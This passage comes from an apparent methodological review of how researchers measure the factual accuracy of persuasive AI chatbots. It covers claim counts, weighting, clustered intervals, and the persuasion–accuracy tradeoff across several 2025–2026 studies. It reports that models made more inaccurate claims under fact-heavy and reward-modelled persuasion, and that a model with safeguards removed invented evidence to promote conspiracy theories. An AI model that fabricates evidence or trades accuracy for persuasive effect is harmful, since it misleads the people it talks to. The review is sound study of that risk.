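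| | Average | Most persuasive conditions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 | 3.9 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% | 1.9 |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation (approximate) | 0.9 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Accurate claims per conversation (approximate) | 4.7 | 15.5 | 3.3 |

The inaccuracy rate nearly doubles, but the number of inaccurate claims rises about sevenfold, because the model also makes about four times as many claims. People in the most persuasive conditions also heard more than three times as many accurate claims. (These figures come from the July 2025 preprint. Hackenburg and colleagues give 22.5 claims and 30.0 percent in the later *Science* version, which makes little difference.)

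The last two rows are approximate because they come from multiplying one average by another. Suppose one conversation has 2 claims, all accurate, and another has 20, of which 10 are inaccurate. The average number of claims is 11 and the average inaccuracy rate is 25 percent, so their product is 2.75. The real average is 5 inaccurate claims per conversation. The product is too low whenever conversations with more claims are also less accurate. If the 19 percent rate for all claims is a better fit for the average conversation, the average number of inaccurate claims rises from 0.9 to about 1.1 and the ratio falls from seven to about six. A researcher with the data can avoid the problem by counting the inaccurate claims in each conversation.

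A person deciding whether to believe a chatbot's next statistic needs the rate, while a regulator who wants to know how much false information a campaign spread needs the count. The count alone can make a model that makes many claims look less reliable than it is. A model that gets 2 of 100 claims wrong is far more reliable than one that gets 1 of 2 wrong, even though it makes twice as many inaccurate claims.

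Some evidence also suggests that the total number of claims is worth reporting in its own right. In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaders made about 37 claims per conversation, or about 12 when limited to the length and speed of human messages. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. This fits the idea that claims persuade whether or not they are true, but the evidence isn't strong because there were only 13 groups and the automated judge's mistakes add noise to the number of accurate claims but not to the total.

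The number of claims also depends on the participants. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot made about two claims per message in every group, whether or not people had been warned that it would try to persuade them. But people who had been given the full warning chatted for longer, so they received 8.9 claims on average, compared with 8.0 for people who had seen no label. The count per message therefore describes only the model's writing, and the count per conversation is needed to show how many claims people received.

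### Giving important claims more weight

These figures all give every claim equal weight. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports some responses that invented titles for books by real authors and one that understated the death rate from pregnancy in the United States. Each counts as one error, but only the understated death rate could affect a decision about someone's health.

A weighted accuracy rate gives each claim a weight w and an a of 1 if it is accurate or 0 if it isn't:

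weighted rate = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In the invented message about free buses in Calderby, the human fact-checker found two of four claims accurate, an unweighted rate of 50 percent. This excludes a fifth claim that nobody could settle. But the case for free buses depends on the two inaccurate claims, about fare income and passenger growth, because they make the policy look cheap and effective. If these central claims have a weight of 3 and the other two a weight of 1, the accuracy rate is 2/8, or 25 percent.

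The weights are a matter of judgment, including the choice of 3 rather than 2 or 10. With a weight of 2, the rate would be 33 percent. A rater who already knows that a claim is false may also be more inclined to call it central. Harm is even harder to rate because it depends on who reads the claim and what they do next.

These problems are manageable if raters assign the weights before seeing any accuracy scores, using two or three levels and written examples. Two raters should assign them independently and report how often they agree. Even then, the weighted rate works best alongside the ordinary one. Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Rauchfleisch and Jungherr weight claims by importance, so a study that reported only a weighted rate could not be compared with theirs. A simpler option is to report the accuracy of central claims separately, which needs no numerical weights.

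### Why claims from one conversation are not independent

A margin of error usually assumes independent observations, but claims from the same conversation are related. They concern the same policy and respond to the same person's questions, and a model that gets a figure wrong in its first message may build on it in later ones. A thousand claims from 100 conversations therefore contain less information than a thousand claims from a thousand conversations.

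If every conversation has m claims, the *design effect* measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ (rho) measures how alike the claims in one conversation are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than claims from different conversations, and 1 if each conversation's claims are either all accurate or all inaccurate. With 10 claims per conversation and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. A thousand claims then give about as much information as 357 independent ones, and the margin of error is 1.7 times as wide as it would be if the claims were independent.

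A *clustered* interval allows for this without anyone having to know ρ. The researcher first calculates how far each conversation as a whole departs from what the overall rate predicts, and then squares and adds up those departures:

standard error = √( Σ (accurate claims in conversation i − nᵢ × overall rate)² ) / total claims

Suppose five conversations contain ten claims each, and one conversation contains all five inaccurate claims. The overall accuracy rate is 90 percent, an average of 9 accurate claims per conversation. One conversation has 5 accurate claims and the other four have 10, so the squared differences from the average add up to 16 + 4 = 20, and the standard error is √20 / 50, or 8.9 percentage points. Treating the 50 claims as independent gives 4.2 points. Five conversations are too few for a trustworthy interval, but the arithmetic is the same for a thousand. Researchers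 can get a similar result by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing whole conversations at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the rate each time.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report an accuracy of 95.7 percent, with a clustered 95 percent interval of 95.3 to 96.1. Treating all 12,681 claims as independent gives the same interval to one decimal place, so inaccurate claims can't have been heavily concentrated in a few conversations in this study. Nobody could have known that in advance, and the two intervals could differ considerably for a model that builds its whole argument on one invented study.

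Clustering by conversation still treats two conversations about the same policy as independent, even though a model may repeat the same wrong statistic in both. Across Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's 60 issues, the accuracy rate ranged from 83.5 to 99.3 percent, and five issues were below 90 percent. If the issues' rates have a standard deviation of about 3 points, which would fit that range, treating the issues as a sample from a larger set would give an interval of roughly ±0.8 points, about twice as wide as the published one. The published interval is right for a statement about these 60 issues, but a statement about the model's accuracy on British politics in general needs the wider one. Even the wider interval assumes that the issues are typical, and the researchers picked them because AI had been persuasive on them before.

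None of these intervals includes the judge's mistakes.

### What to publish

Readers can recompute any of these figures from a file with one row per claim. The file doesn't have to include the conversations, which researchers often have good reasons to withhold. For their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts and the measures they computed from the rest. They withheld the other transcripts because many contain personal data, and because someone could use transcripts labeled with their persuasive effects to train a more persuasive model. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr put their data and code in an online repository. They also report the main features of the score distribution in their paper, so readers can recalculate the headline figure in several ways from the paper alone.

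| Column in the file | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy score from 0 to 100 | Calculate the average or use a different cut-off |
| Label for claims that the judge could not settle | Include them, drop them or count them separately |
| Conversation and message number | Weight by conversation, count claims per message, calculate clustered intervals |
| Issue | Find the issues with low accuracy and cluster by issue |
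| Model, prompt and other experimental conditions | Repeat each comparison |
| Importance of the claim, if anyone rated it | Try different weights |

The file also needs to list every conversation, including refusals and those without claims, or readers can't calculate how many inaccurate claims the average person heard. The text of the claims is worth adding once someone has checked it for personal details, since a chatbot may repeat what a participant told it.

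If even the scores have to stay private, a paper can report how many claims received each score under each prompt and model. Readers can use these counts to recalculate the average and the pooled rate at any cut-off, but not to weight by conversation or calculate a clustered interval, so the paper has to report the conversation-weighted figures and clustered intervals itself.

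## How measurement choices shape the reported tradeoff

A persuasion–accuracy tradeoff is measured as a difference in accuracy between conditions, so any measurement choice that affects one condition more than another can create a tradeoff, hide it or change its size. The best-known evidence comes from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Studies with other units, topics and models have produced conflicting results, partly because they measured different things.

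### What the 2025 experiments found

Across all models and conditions, the automated checker rated 81 percent of claims accurate and gave them an average score of 77. The comparisons between conditions show more:

| Comparison | Accuracy rate | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025), information prompt against other prompts | 62% against 78% | Higher |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment, same comparison | 56% against 70% | Higher |
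| GPT-4.5, third experiment, same comparison | 72% against 82% | Higher |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version against August 2024 version | 12.5 points lower | 3.5 points higher |
| Llama models, with reward modelling against without | 2.2 points lower | 2.3 points higher |
| Llama models, with fine-tuning against without | 4.9 points higher | No significant change |
| Larger against smaller open models | Higher | 1.8 points higher per tenfold increase in training compute |

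The information prompt was the most persuasive of the eight prompts. On average it moved people 2.3 points more than a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. It also reduced the accuracy of the two most persuasive models by 10 to 16 points. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o lost significantly less accuracy.

With *reward modelling*, the persuading model writes at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on past conversations, picks the one it predicts will be most persuasive. *Fine-tuning* here means further training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. It made the Llama models (open models from Meta) more accurate but not detectably more persuasive. The training set included conversations with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have improved partly by imitating that model's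 more accurate replies.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a range of open models for conversation in the same way, and the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Grok-3, a large model from xAI, also doesn't fit the tradeoff well, because it was about as accurate as much smaller models but less persuasive than GPT-4.5 or the newer GPT-4o. The tradeoff therefore applies only to certain ways of making a model persuasive.

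### Does falsehood itself persuade?

False claims could make a message more persuasive, because there is no limit to how striking invented evidence can be. They could also be a byproduct of persuasive methods that make a model state more factual claims than it can get right. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In the second experiment, the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 points higher than with the ordinary information prompt. Persuasion was 0.7 points lower, which was not a significant difference. The researchers take this as some evidence that false claims are a byproduct.

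The test is weak because the instruction hardly changed accuracy. Suppose a conversation contains 20 claims, an accurate claim moves people by 0.3 points (about what the study found per claim), and an inaccurate claim moves them twice as far. Raising the inaccurate share by 2.5 percentage points adds half an inaccurate claim per conversation, so persuasion would rise by only 0.15 points. The estimate has a margin of error of about 1 point, which is far too wide to detect an increase that small.

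It is also odd that a model told to fabricate produced so few additional falsehoods. It may not have followed the instruction, or it may already have been inventing a lot under the ordinary information prompt. Or the checker may have rated many of the fabricated claims as accurate, in which case its other accuracy figures could also be too high. A professional who read a hundred conversations from this condition could probably tell which explanation is right.

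The other test was a regression across all the conditions in each experiment, which Hackenburg and colleagues set up like this:

average attitude change = a + b × (inaccurate claims) + c × (all claims)

Here b measures how much more persuasive a conversation becomes when an inaccurate claim replaces an accurate one. It was not significantly positive in any of the experiments.

This is evidence against false claims having a large advantage, but it could easily miss a small one. Conditions with many claims also tend to have many inaccurate claims, which makes b hard to estimate precisely. The checker's mistakes also bias b towards zero, because some claims counted as inaccurate are true and some of the others are false.

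### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

A stronger test is to have models argue for positions that the evidence contradicts. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the January preprint of the conspiracy study mentioned earlier, reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o was randomly assigned to argue for or against it.

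The researchers had GPT-4 list the factual claims in each reply. A Perplexity search model then scored each claim separately from 0 to 100. They collected 95,705 claims, or about 40 per conversation. The table gives average scores, not accuracy rates. It also gives the average change in belief from before to after the conversation.

| Version of GPT-4o | Accuracy, arguing against | Accuracy, arguing for | Belief change, arguing against | Belief change, arguing for |
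|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 79 | 70 | −12.1 | +13.7 |
| Standard | 89 | 77 | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to be accurate | 91 | 90 | −11.2 | +4.8 |

In the first two experiments, the prompt explicitly allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. The model was less accurate when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one, but it changed people's beliefs by about the same amount in both cases.

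In the third experiment, the model was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This nearly eliminated the accuracy gap and made arguments for conspiracy theories much less persuasive, while arguments against them remained about as effective as before. Someone using the model to promote a conspiracy theory therefore faces a tradeoff between accuracy and persuasiveness.

Part of that loss came from the model not always arguing its assigned side. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a conspiracy theory, it did not do so in its first reply, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. This implies that belief rose by about 8 points in the rest. Roughly half of the 7-point drop in effectiveness from the standard model to the accurate one therefore came from weaker arguments, and half from the model failing to argue its side. This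 estimate comes from comparing separate experiments with different participants, because Costello and colleagues did not randomly assign the accuracy instruction.

The checker is unlikely to have had a strong bias against claims simply for supporting a conspiracy theory, because with the accuracy instruction, claims for conspiracy theories scored 90 and claims against them scored 91. A smaller bias remains possible, because some of the conversations that produced the score of 90 ended up arguing against the theory.

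This result may not carry over to ordinary politics. A model can cite plenty of real studies for or against a higher minimum wage, so an instruction to be accurate should reduce its persuasiveness less than it would for a model arguing that the moon landing was faked. Accurate claims also did not guarantee a fair argument. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the highest accuracy scores, belief still rose by 8 to 13 points, depending on the experiment.

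### The opposite result in Canada

In Lin and colleagues' experiment on the 2025 Canadian election, messages from the AI that avoided facts scored 4.7 points lower on average than ordinary ones (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 5.8).

Using facts also made the AI more persuasive, at least when it argued for the Conservative candidate, Pierre Poilievre. The share of participants who intended to vote for him rose by 7.2 percentage points after an ordinary conversation with the pro-Poilievre AI, but by only 2.5 points when the AI was instructed to avoid facts. The more persuasive version was therefore also the more accurate one, the reverse of a tradeoff. For his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney, the instruction made no significant difference to vote choice. In Poland, the same instruction had no significant effect on accuracy.

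Whole-passage scoring probably explains part of the Canadian result, because claim extraction would have removed much of the vague praise that lowered these messages' scores. But vagueness alone doesn't easily explain why avoiding facts lowered the pro-Poilievre AI's score by about 7 points and the pro-Carney AI's by only about 2, so the judge may also have scored pro-Poilievre messages more harshly.

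The two studies also compared different ranges of fact counts. Lin and colleagues compared an ordinary number of facts with almost none, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared a very large number with an ordinary one. A model might have enough good evidence for a normal conversation and start making mistakes only when prompted for more. Both results could then be correct, with accuracy highest at a moderate number of facts.

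### The same procedure on a 2026 model

When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr repeated the 2025 procedure on GPT-5.6 in August 2026, the checker rated 95.7 percent of claims accurate, compared with 62 percent for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the same prompt.

GPT-5.6 made 2.01 claims per message, almost three times the 2025 average of 0.70. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that newer models may be able to provide more information without the same loss of accuracy. But the 2025 average covers every model and prompt in those experiments, including small models and prompts that called for few facts. Under the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, or roughly 3.5 per message if its conversations were of average length.

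In a like-for-like comparison, the 2026 model made fewer claims per message than GPT-4o. It also had shorter conversations, with only about 8.5 claims in each, so it had less need to use obscure or doubtful facts. Some of the improvement in accuracy may therefore come from making fewer claims rather than from a better model.

The 2026 study used only the information prompt, so it can't show whether GPT-5.6 would have been more accurate under another one. But because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, the information prompt could have lowered GPT-5.6's measured accuracy by at most 4.3 points. In the 2025 comparisons for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the drop was between 10 and 16 points.

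### What each choice does to the tradeoff

The table shows how each choice would probably change the measured gap between a fact-heavy prompt and other prompts.

| Choice or problem | Likely effect on the tradeoff | Do data show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit: scoring whole messages instead of claims | Shrinks or reverses it | The Canadian result fits, but the prompts differed too |
| Extraction: splitting sentences more finely | Shrinks it | Not tested by prompt |
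| Extraction: missing invented anecdotes | Enlarges it | Not tested |
| Checker: more false alarms on specific claims | Enlarges it | Not tested directly, but the 2026 result suggests a limited effect |
| Checker: more missed errors on specific claims | Shrinks it | Not tested |
| Counting unverifiable claims as inaccurate | Enlarges it | Not tested by prompt, but the overall averages suggest a limited effect |
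| Cut-off: raising it from 50 to 90 | Enlarges it if specific claims are often slightly wrong | Not tested, though average scores show the same pattern |
| Counting inaccurate claims per conversation | Enlarges it | Yes |
| Counting accurate claims per conversation | Reverses it | Yes |

The two professionals who validated the 2025 checker scored whole messages as well as individual claims, so researchers could use those ratings to test how the choice of scoring unit affects the reported tradeoff. If their whole-message scores are lower than their claim scores mainly for messages with few claims, whole-message scoring would shrink the reported tradeoff even with human judges.

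The treatment of unverifiable claims matters less if few claims scored exactly 50. In the 2026 study, about half of the claims that counted as inaccurate did, but in 2025 the share was probably smaller. The overall 2025 figures give a rough estimate. Claims above the cut-off averaged about 93 in 2026. If the same was true in 2025, the 81 percent of claims rated accurate contributed about 75 points to the overall average of 77:

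0.81 × 93 ≈ 75.3

The other 19 percent contributed the remaining 1.7 points, so their average score was about 9. Even if accurate claims averaged only 90, the inaccurate ones would have averaged about 22. Most of them must therefore have scored well below 50, so the checker rated them false, or at least gave them a low score for lack of evidence. This estimate combines all prompts, so scores of exactly 50 could still have been more common under the information prompt.

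Anyone with the data could check whether unverifiable or plainly false claims caused the tradeoff by comparing accuracy rates with average scores. A claim that falls from 95 to 50 loses 45 points, while one that falls to 0 loses 95. GPT-4o's average score should therefore differ between prompts by only about 7 points if unverifiable claims caused the 16-point gap in its accuracy rate, and by about 15 if plainly false claims did.

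Switching from rates to counts has the largest effect. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, multiplying the number of claims by the accuracy rate gives approximately:

| | Information prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per conversation | More than 25 | Fewer than 10 |
| Accuracy rate | 62% | 78% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | At least 9 | About 2 or fewer |
| Accurate claims per conversation | At least 15 | Fewer than 8 |

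The information prompt exposed people to more than four times as many inaccurate claims and about twice as many accurate ones. Critics and defenders can therefore use correct figures to describe the same conversations as either full of falsehoods or unusually informative.

### Are specific claims just easier to mark false?

The main alternative explanation for the tradeoff is that a fact-heavy prompt produces specific claims, which a checker can prove wrong, while a vague prompt produces text that no one can score. For example, a checker can mark "Hospital waiting lists grew by 412,000 last year" as false if the real number is 200,000, but can't disprove "Hospital waiting lists are getting out of hand."

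Leaving vague statements unscored doesn't automatically bias an accuracy rate, because the rate covers only scored claims. If a vague message contains two checkable claims and both are wrong, its accuracy rate is zero. Comparing accuracy rates becomes unfair if unscored statements are less accurate than scored ones, or if the checker rejects specific claims that are true.

Invented anecdotes are the most likely false statements to escape. Suppose GPT-4o made nine scored claims per conversation under the other prompts, of which 78 percent, or about seven, were accurate. To bring the rate down to 62 percent, the extractor would have to have missed a little more than two false statements per conversation:

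7 / (9 + 2.3) ≈ 62%

The storytelling prompt could easily produce that many, since it told the model to describe a person who did not exist. But it was only one of the seven other prompts, and most of them gave the model no reason to invent people. Missing anecdotes could explain some of the gap but probably not most of it. A researcher could check this by removing the storytelling conversations and recalculating the difference.

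A more serious possibility is that the checker wrongly rejected true claims. But this could explain all of GPT-4o's 16-point gap only if the checker rejected roughly a quarter of the true claims made under the information prompt. In 2026 it flagged only 4.3 percent of all claims made under that prompt, so it evidently does not reject claims just because they are specific.

GPT-5.6 might have used better-documented facts than GPT-4o did, which would make its true claims easier to confirm. This could explain a moderate difference in false alarms between the two years, but hardly a rise from about 5 percent to 25 percent. The results on model size support the same conclusion. Larger open models were more accurate even though, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, increases in scale tended to bring more claims as well as more persuasion. A checker that rated messages lower for being detailed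 would have made those models look less accurate.

### How much of the 2025 tradeoff is real?

Measurement may inflate the tradeoff because several problems could lower measured accuracy most under the information prompt. Claims that name a source can be wrong in more ways, claims that the checker couldn't settle were probably often counted as inaccurate, and some claims that were true when made may have been out of date when checked. All three problems should be more common in conversations full of recent statistics.

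The validation could not have detected them, because it covered only the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell less under the information prompt. The tradeoff under reward modelling for the Llama models is also so small that minor errors could produce it. If about three-quarters of the claims were true, a 3-point rise in the false-alarm rate would be enough to lower measured accuracy by 2.2 points.

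However, the researchers assigned prompts and models at random and used the same checker throughout. A checker that was too harsh overall would lower measured accuracy in every condition, so that can't explain why the information prompt did worse. The same pattern appeared with two different models under the information prompt and again with the newer version of GPT-4o. Average scores gave substantively the same results as accuracy rates. The checker may also have missed more false claims under the information prompt, which would make the real gap larger than the published one.

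The second case is stronger for the large gaps. The known problems can't easily explain differences of 10 to 16 points, and the same checker's 2026 results make a very high false-alarm rate unlikely. Most of the drop in accuracy for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 was probably real, although its size is uncertain by several points. The 2.2-point drop from reward modelling is much less certain and should be checked against human ratings before anyone relies on it.

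### Differences in model, topic and date

Even a real tradeoff in one study may not apply to other models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models with either the 2025 information prompt or a plain instruction to persuade. Its two experiments involved 19,145 Americans and covered the minimum wage and lower state college tuition for immigrants without legal status.

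Across the experiments, the information prompt made Claude and Grok models more persuasive and GPT models less persuasive. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 raised the share of people who took its side by 12.7 percentage points with the information prompt and 17.1 points with the plain one. The other three models were more persuasive with the information prompt, but by less than 2 points, which could be due to chance.

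If the information prompt makes GPT-4.1 less accurate as well as less persuasive, there is no tradeoff for that model. Researchers therefore need to measure persuasion and accuracy on the same conversations, rather than take each result from a different model.

The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o has a related problem. OpenAI changed the model's training between August 2024 and March 2025, and the changes could have affected length, tone and the use of statistics at the same time. The newer version was more persuasive and less accurate, but this doesn't show that training for persuasion caused the loss of accuracy. The reward-modelling result is better evidence on that question because the researchers controlled the method, but its effect is also the smallest.

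**Topic** could also matter. Good evidence may have been easy to find on the 60 issues that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose, which would make models both especially persuasive and more accurate on them. Accuracy in 2026 varied widely between issues, so a different selection could change the overall figure by several points. Calculating the 2025 accuracy rate for only these 60 issues would remove this difference between the studies.

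GPT-4.5's results show how much accuracy can vary between experiments. Under the information prompt, its accuracy rate was 56 percent in the second 2025 experiment and 72 percent in the third. Under the other prompts, it rose from 70 to 82 percent. Both experiments used the same set of issues and the same checker, but changes to the model, the participants, the mix of experimental conditions or the material online could have contributed to the difference.

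These increases of 12 and 16 points are about as large as the effect of the information prompt. They don't undermine the comparison between prompts within each experiment, because anything that changed between experiments affected both groups. But they are a reason for caution about the 34-point difference between GPT-4o in 2025 and GPT-5.6 in 2026, because the model, issues, conversation length and date all changed together.

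A cleaner comparison would give both models the information prompt and a plain prompt, on the same issues and in the same week, and have one checker rate all the claims. Measuring accuracy this way would not require new participants, because the models could reply to messages that people have already written, as Lin and colleagues had 12 models do. This would work for as long as OpenAI keeps the March 2025 version of GPT-4o available.
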